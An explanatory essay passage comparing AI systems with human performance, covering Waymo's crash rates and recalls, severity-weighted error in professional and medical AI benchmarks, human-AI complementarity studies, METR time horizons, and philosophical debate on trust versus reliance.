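Insurance claims provide a partly separate check. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a 25.3-million-mile comparison in which Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers. Compared with people driving the newest cars, which have better safety equipment, the reductions were 86% and 90%. Claims don't depend on whether anybody called the police, and they concern damage for which the insured side may be liable. The insurer Swiss Re led the comparison, but Waymo took part.

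The size of the advantage depends on the kind of crash. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites an earlier study by Waymo's researchers, covering 7.1 million miles, that found 80% fewer injury crashes but only 55% fewer police-reported crashes overall. It also describes a study in which Mohamed Abdel-Aty and Shengxuan Ding (2024) matched 2,100 crashes of automated cars with 35,113 crashes of ordinary ones. The automated cars were less likely to crash in most conditions, but more likely to crash when turning and at dawn or dusk. The result for turning seems to conflict with Waymo's low crash numbers at intersections, but Abdel-Aty and Ding included cars with driver assistance, in which a person is still responsible for the driving, so their study is weak evidence about Waymo in particular.

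Outside researchers can check Waymo's crashes against legally required reports, but they also need mileage to calculate a crash rate. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* points out that this limits such studies to companies that publish their mileage, so Waymo's results may not hold for driverless cars in general. In October 2023, a car operated by Cruise, then Waymo's main American rival, hit a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path. The Cruise car then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. California suspended Cruise's permits, Cruise recalled 950 cars, and its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business the following year.

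### Average drivers and careful ones

Waymo compares its cars with everyone who drives in the area, including people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. That is the right comparison for estimating what happens when robotaxis replace a typical mix of human driving. But a sober, attentive driver considering a robotaxi wants to know whether it drives better than they do, and this comparison doesn't show that.

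Removing the worst drivers from the benchmark would lower it, though probably not by enough to change the result. About 30% of American road deaths involve a drunk driver. If the same is true of serious-injury crashes, removing those crashes but keeping all the miles would lower the benchmark from 0.21 to about 0.15 per million miles. Waymo's rate would still be more than 90% lower. To match it, careful drivers would need about one nineteenth as many serious crashes per mile as the average driver, or about one seventh at the unfavourable end of Waymo's interval. Some might manage that on quiet roads, but they can't prevent other people from hitting them.

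Nobody can calculate a careful driver's crash rate directly, because nobody records how many miles people drive while sober and paying attention. Waymo's researchers instead built a model of a driver who is unimpaired and always watching the hazard. In 2022 they reported that this modeled driver would have prevented 62.5% of a small set of reconstructed fatal crashes in which it had to respond to another driver's error, while Waymo's software would have prevented 75%. The software's lead here is much smaller than its lead over average drivers, but this is a harder test, since real people are not always attentive.

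Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles that aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and to make the roads safer overall. The Act doesn't say how to convert the "careful and competent" standard into a crash rate. British courts use a similar phrase when they decide whether someone drove carelessly, but they judge one incident at a time.

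A collision in Santa Monica shows why the comparison is difficult. In January 2026, a Waymo hit a child near an elementary school. According to Waymo, the child ran out from behind a tall parked vehicle and the car braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact. In Waymo's model, an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. But the model used the same starting speed of 17 mph, and a careful driver who saw children arriving for school might have been going more slowly. NHTSA is investigating whether the car was cautious enough.

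### School buses

Some safety advocates call Waymo's data incomplete (Hawkins, 2026). One clear gap is that the published rates count crashes, so a car can break an important traffic law many times without affecting those rates.

American drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights because children may be crossing the road. On 20 August 2025 Waymo produced a software release with a new way of predicting what other road users were about to do, and it installed the release widely in mid-September. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the software already had a feature that kept the cars out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. With the new predictions, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and drove on.

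All 3,067 vehicles involved had the fault. In the incident that led NHTSA to open an investigation, a Waymo stopped, then drove around the front of a school bus and past its extended stop arm. NHTSA noted that the car passed near students getting off. Waymo's engineers identified the cause in October and repaired the whole fleet between 5 and 17 November. Police had issued 12 citations that Waymo linked to the fault, and there were no collisions.

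The Austin school district counted 19 violations and asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children were travelling to and from school. Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, wrote to ask whether Waymo had done so or planned to.

Human drivers also pass stopped school buses illegally. School bus drivers' counts suggest that Americans do so roughly 40 million times a year, or about 12 times per million miles driven. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, so at the human rate they would have passed more than 200 buses in the nine weeks before the repair was complete. Citations and official complaints catch only some violations, and robotaxis may meet school buses more or less often than other cars. Even so, it isn't clear that Waymo's faulty software was worse than people on this measure. The error was unusual because one software change introduced it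 in every car at once.

Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) describes a query that NHTSA opened in November 2026 into 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the repair was complete. NHTSA will assess whether the repair was adequate and why the later incidents happened.

This doesn't yet show that the repair failed. The faulty version was on the road for about nine weeks, while the period since the repair is up to 50 weeks. If there had been 10 incidents before the repair and 15 in the 50 weeks after it, most would have come afterwards, but the weekly rate would have fallen by more than 70%. We can't do this calculation with the real numbers because NHTSA's filing marks the total as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After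 the Software Fix* (2026). Waymo says it has had no citations since March.

At least one later incident had a different cause. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, describes it in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January a Waymo in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. It then sent a question to Waymo's remote assistance staff, who advise the cars in unusual situations: "is this a school bus with active signals?" A person in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove on. Five other vehicles, all ordinary passenger cars, also passed the bus. The decisive mistake was human, but it belongs in Waymo's record because the car's driving depended on the answer.

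### Power cuts, floods and closed lanes

Remote assistance can also fail for many cars at once. When a power cut turned off traffic lights across much of San Francisco in December 2025, robotaxis stopped in the road and Waymo suspended its service. eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* attributes this to the cars' inability to drive without working signals. Waymo said instead that its software treats a dead traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes requests confirmation from a person, and that the power cut produced so many requests at once that the answers came late. It also said its cars had crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dead traffic lights that day without trouble.

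If Waymo is right, most cars handled the situation well individually and the failure came from the staff they all shared, which makes it a common-cause failure like the one at Browns Ferry. Stalled cars can delay ambulances and fire engines, but they appear in crash statistics only if somebody hits them.

Waymo has also recalled its cars over rare road conditions. Owners normally take recalled cars to a garage, but Waymo owns all its cars, so it can change their software or restrict where they drive.

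| Report filed | Fault | Vehicles | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Drove on while a school bus was still stopped | 3,067 | New software, November 2025 |
| May 2026 | Slowed but did not stop for flooded lanes on faster roads | 3,791 | Kept cars away from roads likely to flood, while working on a final repair |
| July 2026 | Entered freeway construction zones | 3,871 | New software, June 2026 |
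| November 2026 | Entered closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | Stopped using freeways, while working on a repair |
| November 2026 | Did not respond properly to police hand signals | 4,488 | New software, 6 November 2026 |

The flood recall followed a single event on 20 April. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), an empty Waymo on a 40 mph road detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed, but drove on. In Reason's terms this was a mistake, because the car detected the hazard but carried out the wrong plan.

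The freeway failures came in groups. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 entries into construction zones on three days. One car drove past ramp closure signs in Phoenix on 11 April, and five did so on 19 April. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane. The software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much weight to avoiding some other hazard. A human driver might make the same error, but seven people would be unlikely to make it in one area on one day unless the signs were very poor.

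Waymo took its cars off freeways, changed the software and returned them on 25 June. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) cites NHTSA's next recall notice, which describes at least eight more cases of Waymos entering closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo updated the software again on 6 November to keep cars away from closed lanes. Three days later, three more drove into lanes that workers had closed with cones. Another Waymo tried to overtake police who were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock, and briefly drove onto the shoulder.

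California then barred Waymo from the state's freeways. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) quotes a spokesman for the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, who called the freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo stopped using freeways nationwide soon afterwards. It has reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents.

The hand-signal recall did follow a collision. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes a car that was following a police officer's directions when something temporarily blocked its view of the officer.

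The November recalls each covered 4,488 cars, apparently the whole fleet. Rivers gives that number, and Wilkins gives more than 4,400. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* mentions a report that put the number at 3,871, but that is the number in NHTSA's document on the earlier freeway recall, so the report probably repeated an old figure.

Waymo had issued recalls before. In December 2023, two of its cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck within minutes of each other because the software misjudged how the truck would move while being towed at an odd angle. Waymo recalled 444 vehicles. It recalled 672 in 2024 after a car hit a utility pole, and 1,212 in 2025 because of collisions with gates and chains.

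### Past miles and the next software release

The freeway failures can't affect Waymo's published comparison because they caused no injuries and happened on a type of road that the benchmark excludes. Freeway crashes happen at higher speeds, and workers in a closed lane have little protection, so the low injury rate on city streets is weak evidence about safety on freeways.

Even on city streets, the rate is an average over many versions of the software. Waymo combines them because splitting the miles would leave too few crashes in each group to compare usefully. The release with the school bus fault drove perhaps 18 million miles, about 7% of the total, before Waymo finished replacing it. If that release had doubled the rate of injury crashes, the overall rate would have risen only from 0.67 to about 0.71 per million miles. A normal release would be expected to cause 0.2 serious-injury crashes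 over that distance, so a much worse one could easily cause none.

A software fault shared by every car could also do a lot of damage before it showed up in the average crash rate. Over 271.3 million miles, Waymo's cars have had 55 fewer serious crashes than human drivers would have had. A fault that caused a serious crash in one of every 80 cars on the same day would cancel that benefit. Nothing close to this has happened, and Waymo tests each release before using it widely. But the risk is hard to estimate from past miles, because independent human drivers have no equivalent of a faulty software release.

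For a trip across San Francisco, the evidence clearly favours a Waymo over an ordinary taxi. Taxi drivers may be safer than the average driver, but they would have to be many times safer to match the Waymo. California's regulators had no comparable evidence when they considered freeways in November. They had a list of cars that had driven into construction zones, some after two software repairs.

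## Is an AI system as accurate as a person also as useful?

Waymo publishes separate crash rates for serious injuries and for injuries of any kind. Comparisons of AI and human office work usually use a single error rate, which counts a mistake that costs a few dollars the same as one that costs a very large sum.

Suppose an insurance office tries an experienced clerk, an AI system and a trainee on similar claims. The clerk gets 10 claims in 1,000 wrong, and each error costs the office $100. The AI system also gets 10 in 1,000 wrong. Most of its errors cost $20, but one claim in 10,000 leads to an error that costs $50,000. The trainee gets 20 in 1,000 wrong, at $20 each. The office can compare them by severity-weighted loss, which multiplies the number of errors of each kind by the cost per error and adds up the results.

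| | Clerk | AI system | Trainee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors per 1,000 claims | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Cheap errors | 10 at $100 | 9.9 at $20 | 20 at $20 |
| Expensive errors | none | 0.1 at $50,000 | none |
| Loss per 1,000 claims | $1,000 | about $5,200 | $400 |

The trainee has the highest error rate but the smallest loss. The AI system has the same error rate as the clerk but loses five times as much money.

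A short trial of 1,000 claims would have only about a 10% chance of including one of the AI system's expensive errors. In the other 90% of such trials, the AI system would lose about $200 and look like the best of the three. The office would need to try it on about 30,000 claims to have a 95% chance of seeing an expensive error.

### How bad the errors are in professional work

Few studies measure the consequences of errors, but some ask experts to rate the errors. *GDPval*, an OpenAI study by Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), tested AI models on tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience supplied the tasks from their own work. Other experts in the same occupation compared each model's work with a professional's, without being told which was which. They rated the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the professional's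 in 47.6% of comparisons.

A win rate does not measure how bad the losing work was, so the researchers asked more experts to rate GPT-5's work on the tasks it had lost.

| Rating of GPT-5's losing work | Share of ratings |
|---|---|
| Better than the professional's after all | 23% |
| Acceptable, but the professional's was better | about 48% |
| Bad and unfit for use | about 26% |
| Catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud | about 3% |

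GPT-5 lost about 60% of its comparisons, so a little under 2% of all its work was catastrophic by this measure. Nobody rated the severity of the professionals' losing work, so we can't tell whether professionals produce catastrophic work less often.

Patwardhan and colleagues also estimated how much money the models could save. An expert's work on a task cost $361 on average, and reviewing a model's attempt cost $86. If experts let GPT-5 try each task once and redid whatever wasn't good enough, the average cost would fall to about $306. The researchers acknowledge that this $55 saving leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes. If reviewers missed one in ten of the catastrophic attempts, about one task in 550 would result in serious damage, and average damage above about $30,000 would wipe out the saving. But the researchers also assume that the expert's own work is always good enough and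 never needs a review, which favours people.

Medical researchers have gone further in measuring severity. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, adapted 100 real questions that doctors had sent to specialists. They listed 4,249 actions a doctor might take in response, such as ordering a urine test, and had specialists rate the harm from taking a wrong action or omitting a right one. The researchers have since added models from 2026. Following the AI's advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% of cases for the best system and 24.6% for the worst, compared with 37% for doing nothing.

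More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, which are hard to notice because an incomplete answer can look complete. The true rates may be lower, since the program that marked the answers often counted an action as omitted if the AI had implied it without stating it.

An AI system and a person can also be equally accurate but make different kinds of errors. *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared five older models with ten physicians on questions such as whether a patient needed to see a doctor in person. GPT-4o was right 91.7% of the time and the physicians 90.5%, but most of the models recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did. An unnecessary visit wastes time and money, while a missed one can delay treatment, so the two groups' errors would have different consequences even if they were equally common. The reference answers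 were majority votes of three physicians, which probably raised the physicians' score because each would have been marked partly against their own vote.

As AI agents improve, their remaining errors may become harder to spot. *MBABench-2.0* (2026) tested agents that build financial spreadsheets. Among the weaker agents, 47% of failed attempts came from errors in building or delivering the spreadsheet, such as formulas that displayed an error message or answer cells left blank. Among the stronger agents, which failed less often, only 13% of failed attempts came from such errors, and 85% came from misreading the task or from poor professional judgement, such as comparing a profit figure that included other income with a budget that didn't. The stronger agents made no fewer errors of this second kind than the weaker ones. A mismatched profit figure is harder to spot than a blank cell because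 the reader has to know the accounts to question it.

### When a less accurate partner is worth more

An AI system can be useful without replacing a person. Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, objects to researchers calling AI systems unsafe for laboratories because the systems identify fewer than 70% of hazards. If a scientist notices 80% of hazards and an AI system notices 70%, and their misses are independent, together they will miss only 6% (0.2 × 0.3). If the scientist is so tired that they notice only half the hazards, together they will miss 15%.

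How much an AI system helps depends on which hazards it misses as well as how many. The table pairs the scientist who notices 80% of hazards with four different AI systems.

| AI system | Hazards that both miss |
|---|---|
| Notices 70%, and its misses are independent of the scientist's | 6% |
| Notices 90%, but misses only hazards that the scientist also misses | 10% |
| Notices 70%, with an error correlation of 0.41 | 13.5% |
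| Notices 80%, and misses exactly the same hazards as the scientist | 20% |

An AI system that notices 70% of hazards can be a better partner than one that notices 90%, if its misses overlap less with the person's. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* found a correlation of 0.41 between people and a model. The figure might differ for laboratory hazards, but at 0.41, pairing the 70% system with a person who notices 80% would prevent 6.5 misses per 100 hazards, compared with 14 if their misses were independent.

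These figures also depend on the scientist checking every warning and acting on the right ones, which Radpour recognises may not happen. An AI system that warned about everything would flag 100% of hazards, but the scientist would soon ignore it. Hazards are also an easy case, because one correct warning is enough if the scientist goes and looks. Often a person and an AI system give different answers to a question, and someone has to choose between them.

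### Choosing between two answers

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* shows how difficult that choice is. Its 3,957 questions involved checking AI outputs, such as judging whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe or whether a model was lying. The table compares the most common answer in each committee of three people with Claude Sonnet's answer.

| | Sonnet right | Sonnet wrong | Total |
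|---|---|---|---|
| People right | 49.8% | 12.7% | 62.5% |
| People wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% | 37.5% |
| Total | 65.3% | 34.7% | 100% |

Someone who always chose the right answer when there was one would score 65.3% + 12.7% = 78.0%, so people could add at most 12.7 percentage points to Sonnet's score. That maximum is probably larger than it would be on ordinary work, because the researchers left out tests on which models already did very well.

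The researchers tried rules such as taking the more confident answer, or using the human answer whenever the model's confidence was low, but achieved almost none of this gain. Across 260 combinations of test, confidence measure and type of help, even the best rule for each combination scored 0.3 points lower on average than using the better of the two sources for everything. The rules failed largely because confidence was a weak guide to which answers were right. Given one right answer and one wrong answer from Sonnet, the right one had the higher stated confidence about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For the human committees, where confidence was measured by agreement among the three members, the figure was 64%.

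Showing people the AI's suggestions didn't solve the problem either. In one method, people saw Sonnet's three most likely answers in random order, with a reason for each. In the other, Google's Gemini split the question into parts, filled in the parts it was confident about and left the rest to the person.

| | No help | Sonnet's three answers | No help | Gemini's split questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
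| People right, all questions | 62.5% | 61.7% | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| People right, where the model was wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% | 36.2% | 21.8% |

People who saw the model's suggestions did better on the questions it got right and much worse on those it got wrong, so their overall accuracy barely changed. But their answers became less useful for correcting the model. Someone who always chose the right answer when either the person or the model had it would have scored about 72% when people saw Sonnet's suggestions, down from 78.0% when they didn't.

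The fall from 36.7% to 20.6% looks like overreliance, which means accepting an AI system's answer when it is wrong. The researchers are more cautious, because they didn't design the comparison to prove that the help caused the fall, and they identified the model's mistakes from a separate test, where its answers may have differed from the suggestions people saw. Still, some of the detail is hard to explain any other way. In a test of lie detection, when Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another of its three was right, people who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time. They didn't know which answer was Sonnet's top one, so Sonnet may have given more persuasive reasons for the wrong answer.

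### What happens in trials

An earlier meta-analysis, published in 2024 by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, found a similar pattern. It pooled 106 experiments, published between 2020 and 2023, that compared people, AI systems and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the person or the AI system alone. The combination tended to beat both when people were better at the task than the AI system, and to do worse than the AI system alone when the AI system was better. Radpour cites this meta-analysis in support of adding AI to human work, and it does support that if the alternative is a person working alone.

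As AI systems improve, people are better at fewer tasks, so we might expect a person working with an AI system to do worse than the system alone more often. In a randomised study by Wu and colleagues, 101 American physicians each wrote treatment plans for six of the specialist cases, using ordinary references for two, GPT-5.4 for two, and any tool they liked for the other two. Their plans scored higher with AI than without it, but many AI systems scored higher still on their own.

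These physicians seem to have relied on the AI system too little. They exchanged fewer than two rounds of messages with it on average and often left out good recommendations it had made. If they had added all of GPT-5.4's recommendations to their own plans, they would have scored higher than they did, and higher than GPT-5.4. But most of the severe errors in this evaluation were omissions, which gives longer plans an advantage. In a real clinic, a patient who got every suggested test would have to pay for the tests and wait for the results.

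Other doctors have relied on AI too much. In 2025 Ihsan Qazi and colleagues randomly divided 44 doctors in Pakistan, all trained in using AI, into two groups and gave both groups a language model's advice on six cases. For one group, the researchers had deliberately put errors into the advice on three of the cases. That group scored 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the other group.

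The best evidence from real patients is more encouraging. A Swedish trial of breast cancer screening randomly assigned more than 100,000 women either to the usual reading by two radiologists or to a system in which AI first scored each scan for risk. One radiologist read the low-risk scans and two read the high-risk ones. In 2025 the researchers reported that AI-supported screening detected 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings. In 2026 they reported that 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women appeared between screenings in the AI-supported group, compared with 1.76 in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. The AI system was used mainly to set how many radiologists read each scan. This is an easier way to use a system whose errors differ from a person's, because nobody has to choose between the two verdicts.

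How much a human reviewer adds also depends on their skill. CU Boulder Today's *Think a human reviewer can catch an AI mistake?* (2026) describes a study that compared face recognition algorithms with nearly 4,000 people, whose ability varied widely. The algorithms' judgements were closest to those of the people who scored highest on a standard test. The study measured agreement, not how many of the algorithms' errors people caught, but an average reviewer seems unlikely to catch many errors made by a system that performs like the best reviewers. David Dobolyi, who led the study, thinks organisations should test their human reviewers as well as their software.

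### "Human-level" in definitions of advanced AI

Forecasters often define advanced AI by comparing it with people, but they rarely specify which people or which errors. In a survey from 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked researchers when a machine would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median answer gave a 50% chance by about 2040. A larger survey, which Katja Grace and colleagues ran in 2023, defined "high-level machine intelligence" more strictly, as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The 2,778 researchers who took part gave it a 50% chance by 2047.

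Small changes in wording can move such dates a long way. Researchers in the same survey gave 2116 as the date when it would be possible to automate every occupation fully, 69 years after their date for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply. Yet such machines could presumably do every occupation too. The researchers would probably give earlier dates for both today.

Whether an AI system counts as "better" than a person can depend on how severe its errors are. The AI system in the insurance office has the same error rate as the clerk and presumably costs less, so on a lenient reading it is close to meeting the definition for that task. On a strict reading, its losses also have to be smaller. To lose less than the clerk, it would have to make its $50,000 error on fewer than about one claim in 60,000, instead of one in 10,000. To lose less than the trainee, it would have to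 make that error on fewer than one in 250,000. Two researchers who agreed completely about future AI could therefore give different dates for when it will meet the definition, because they had different workers in mind.

Time horizons, a measure from the research organisation METR, look more precise. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on software tasks and then had AI agents try them. An agent's 50% time horizon is how long skilled people take on tasks that the agent completes in half its attempts. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 110 minutes, and the leading models' horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

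METR leaves out failed human attempts when it estimates how long a task takes people. Suppose four people try a task. One finishes in two hours, another finishes in four and a half, and the other two give up. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, √(2 × 4.5), and rates it as a three-hour task. An agent that succeeds on half of such tasks has a time horizon of three hours, but half the people failed too, so that horizon doesn't show that the agent is less reliable than they are. In METR's main set of tasks, only 286 of about 460 human attempts counted as successes. On the longer tasks, often fewer than half of the human attempts succeeded.

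Kwa and colleagues dropped people's failed attempts because many people failed for reasons that wouldn't apply to an AI agent, such as boredom, and because the payment scheme encouraged them to give up early and move on to another task. Collecting enough attempts to measure how people's success changes with time would also have been expensive. They acknowledge that dropping the failures makes tasks look shorter than they are, and so makes AI agents look less capable.

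They also calculated a time horizon for the people, using the same method as for the models. The people could earn money for up to eight hours on each task, so one might expect a horizon of about eight hours. It came out at about 1.5 hours, which o3 had already passed. Kwa and colleagues think 1.5 hours is artificially low. If an agent's horizon doubles every *d* months, a bar that is *k* times higher takes

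*d* × log₂(*k*)

months longer to reach. With a doubling time of seven months, the gap between 1.5 and eight hours is worth about 17 months. The next table applies the same formula to other ways of reading the comparison.

| Change in the reading | Factor | Effect on the date |
|---|---|---|
| Match people's measured 1.5 hours instead of eight | 5.3 | 17 months earlier |
| Time tasks by how long the code's own maintainers take, instead of outside contractors | 5 to 18 | 16 to 29 months later |
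| Require 80% success instead of 50% | 4 to 6 | 14 to 18 months later |
| Require 99% success instead of 50% | roughly 70 to 200 | 3.5 to 4.5 years later |

The estimate of the maintainers' advantage is based on only a few pieces of METR's own code. The 99% row is an extrapolation, since METR has too few tasks to measure success rates that high. The lower figure is calculated by assuming that an agent is equally likely to fail in every minute of a task, an assumption that *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) explores. The higher figure is calculated by extending METR's own curve from the gap between 50% and 80%. If horizons double every four months, as they may have done more recently, all these shifts shrink by more than 40%.

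Other choices in the analysis have smaller effects. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a correction that cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%, or about two months. The human times are also uncertain. Nguyen and Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reports that METR had an expert's estimate instead of usable human times for 29% of the 228 tasks in its later set. It also found that tasks taking people two minutes were nearly as hard for AI agents as tasks taking 30, so going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. METR's tasks are now too easy for the comparison to continue in its old form. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the 228-task set as nearly saturated, and Nguyen and Fithian report that the chart ended with Claude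 Mythos in May.

The human comparison matters most when someone uses the trend to predict when AI will reach a milestone. In 2023, Richard Ngo defined a "1-month AGI" as an AI that outperforms most knowledgeable people who have a month to do the task. Kwa and colleagues adopted the one-month threshold and estimated that agents would reach a one-month horizon on software tasks around mid-2029, or earlier if the faster recent trend continued. An agent could meet their standard while failing half the tasks. To meet Ngo's, it would have to outperform most knowledgeable people, but on a task that most of them fail, a low success rate might be enough.

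| Definition | Which people | Which errors | How severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom's survey | A typical person in each profession | Open | Open |
| Grace and colleagues' survey | Human workers, whether average or best | Anything that makes work worse | Open |
| Ngo's 1-month AGI | Most knowledgeable people with a month | Open | Open |
| METR's time horizon | People who finished the task | Failing the task's automatic test | Every failure counts the same |

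METR's data cannot fill in the last column, because an agent that leaves a program unfinished and one that deletes the customer's files both score zero. Few of the tasks penalize a single mistake, partly because timing people on such tasks would have been more expensive.

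## Should an AI system as accurate as a person be trusted as much?

Suppose a radiologist and an AI system can each read a patient's scan, and both make the same kinds of errors at the same rates. The patient's chances are the same either way. Many people would still trust the radiologist more, and philosophers disagree about whether that makes sense.

### Relying and trusting

Much of this debate draws on the distinction between trust and reliance in the philosopher Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986). In Baier's account, someone who trusts depends on another person's goodwill, and so can be betrayed. Immanuel Kant's neighbours relied on him without trusting him when they used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them, because he had never undertaken to keep time for them.

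*In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) applies this distinction to AI. Ryan objects to guidelines from the European Commission's expert group, which said that people should be able to trust AI technology itself as well as the people who make it. He compares three accounts of trust. On the rational account, to trust someone is to predict that they will do what you need. On the affective account, you also expect them to do it out of goodwill. On the normative account, you expect them to do it because they ought to, and you can blame them if they don't. Ryan argues that an AI system can satisfy only the rational account, which he considers a description of reliance. His example is a sexist employer who treats his female staff well because he fears legal penalties. They can rely on him while the penalties last, but they would be unwise to trust him.

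The example also suggests why the difference could matter when outcomes are equal. The employer's record is good, but it doesn't show how he would behave if the law changed. Motives help predict behaviour in situations the record doesn't cover. A radiologist who cares about patients will probably ask a colleague about an odd scan, while an AI system's good record on ordinary scans gives less reason to expect that. But this is a reason to doubt that the two error profiles match. If tests showed that they matched on odd scans too, the radiologist's goodwill would no longer help with prediction. It would still matter after an error, because the patient could demand an explanation from the radiologist and perhaps get a sincere apology.

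Kelp and Simion (2024), in *Trustworthy AI*, defend the opposite view, that an AI system can be trustworthy. *Beyond the algorithm* explains that, on their account, being trustworthy means being disposed to meet one's obligations, and goodwill adds to trustworthiness but isn't required. An AI system's obligations come from what its designers built it to do and what it has a history of doing successfully. Much of the dispute with Ryan is about which word to use, since both sides could let a hospital use a well-tested system. Ryan's practical worry is that calling the system trustworthy lets its developers avoid responsibility. He would have patients rely on the software but reserve their trust for the company and the hospital.

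### Can testing alone justify reliance?

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, argue that doctors can be justified in believing an AI system's results without knowing how it reached them. The usual remedy for an opaque program is a second program that explains the first, for example by highlighting the part of a skin image that affected the diagnosis. But doctors then need a reason to believe the second program, which may be just as opaque.

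They propose "computational reliabilism" instead. A doctor may believe a result if it comes from a process that gives right results most of the time. Four kinds of evidence can show this:

- developers have checked the program against known solutions and experimental data
- its results don't depend on some arbitrary feature of the model
- similar programs have a record of successes and failures
- experts have judged it sound

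Doctors already use MRI scanners whose inner workings they can't fully explain.

Durán and Jongsma claim only that a program's reliability can justify believing its output. Suppose a program correctly reports that a premature baby has a raised risk of a dangerous infection. One doctor gives antibiotics at once, to be safe. Another waits for symptoms, also to be safe, because antibiotics have side effects. Both believe the program, but its reliability doesn't determine which of them is right.

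The theory's weak point is the word "reliable". A program that has calculated 3,000 chemotherapy doses correctly in a row could still get 1 in 1,000 wrong, since a program with that error rate has about a 5% chance of such a run. If all 3,000 patients were adults, the record is also weak evidence of the program's accuracy for children. Tests justify relying on a program only for cases like those tested, and only if the error rates they haven't ruled out would be acceptable.

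Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) raise three further objections in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*. One is that a program can hide value judgements. If it recommends a course of chemotherapy, the patient may be unable to find out how it weighed pain against a longer life. Durán and Jongsma answer that programs should list several treatments with their risks. That would help with treatments, but a diagnosis can also contain a hidden judgement about what counts as healthy.

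Another objection is that people may trust opaque programs too much. Véliz and colleagues leave open whether transparency would protect against this. Written reasons, at least, didn't seem to protect the people who saw Claude Sonnet's suggestions on the AI safety questions.

Véliz and colleagues' best objection is that a reliable program can become unreliable. They imagine a program that learns to diagnose serious cancer when a scan is unclear and the patient lives near a toxic factory. If 70% of such patients have serious cancer while the factory is open and 20% after it closes, the program's wrong diagnoses rise from 30 to 80 in every 100 of these patients. The rise may go unnoticed, because a patient who has had unnecessary surgery looks like a patient who has been cured. They say that only randomised trials would reveal the overtreatment. Durán and Jongsma could count such trials among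 their tests, so the objection is a reason to repeat the tests but doesn't defeat their theory. But a doctor who could see that the patient's address had affected the diagnosis might find the fault much sooner.

### How people judge the same error

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, ran five studies, with 2,367 people in total, on how people react when they see a person and a program make errors. In the first, participants used details such as test scores to estimate how well past business students had done, as a percentile among their classmates. The researchers had built a statistical model from the same data. Before the paid round, some participants made 15 practice estimates and saw how close they were, some saw how close 15 of the model's estimates were, some saw both and some saw neither. Everyone then chose whether their own estimates or the model's would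 determine their pay, which was $1 for each of ten estimates within 5 percentiles of the truth.

The model would have earned participants $1.78 on average, and their own estimates $1.38. Yet people who had seen the model's estimates were less likely to choose it than people who hadn't. This was true even for people who had seen both the model's estimates and the human ones, although 83% of them across the five studies had seen the model do better. The effect also appeared when the alternative was another participant's estimates, so pride in one's own judgement can't fully explain it.

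Part of this reaction was reasonable. If the students' percentiles were evenly spread, someone who answered "50" every time would have been off by 25 on average. The model was off by about 23 and the participants by about 27. Participants had been told the model was sophisticated, so they were right to lose some confidence in it when they saw its results, but they were wrong to bet on someone less accurate.

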